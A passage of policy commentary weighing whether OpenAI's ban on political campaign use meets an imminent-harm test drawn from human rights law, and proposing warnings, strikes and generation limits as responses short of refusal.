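Carozza and Nossel suggest a useful test that the Oversight Board takes from international human rights law, which allows limits on expression to prevent serious and imminent real-world harm. The test would easily permit a ban on false election dates but almost certainly not one on honest fundraising emails, and OpenAI's argument that society needs time to adapt doesn't describe an imminent harm. But the Board judges limits on what people may publish, and OpenAI's ban leaves campaigns free to say anything with other tools.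 How much speech the ban suppresses depends on how many good alternatives campaigns have.

Developers can respond to a suspicious request without refusing it or closing the account. Appel recommends warnings, strikes for repeated misuse and limits on how much a user can generate. A limit on quantity suits OpenAI's rule particularly well because the company objects to the scale rather than the wording. A candidate could still get help with one email, but a consultant asking for 5,000 versions would reach the limit.
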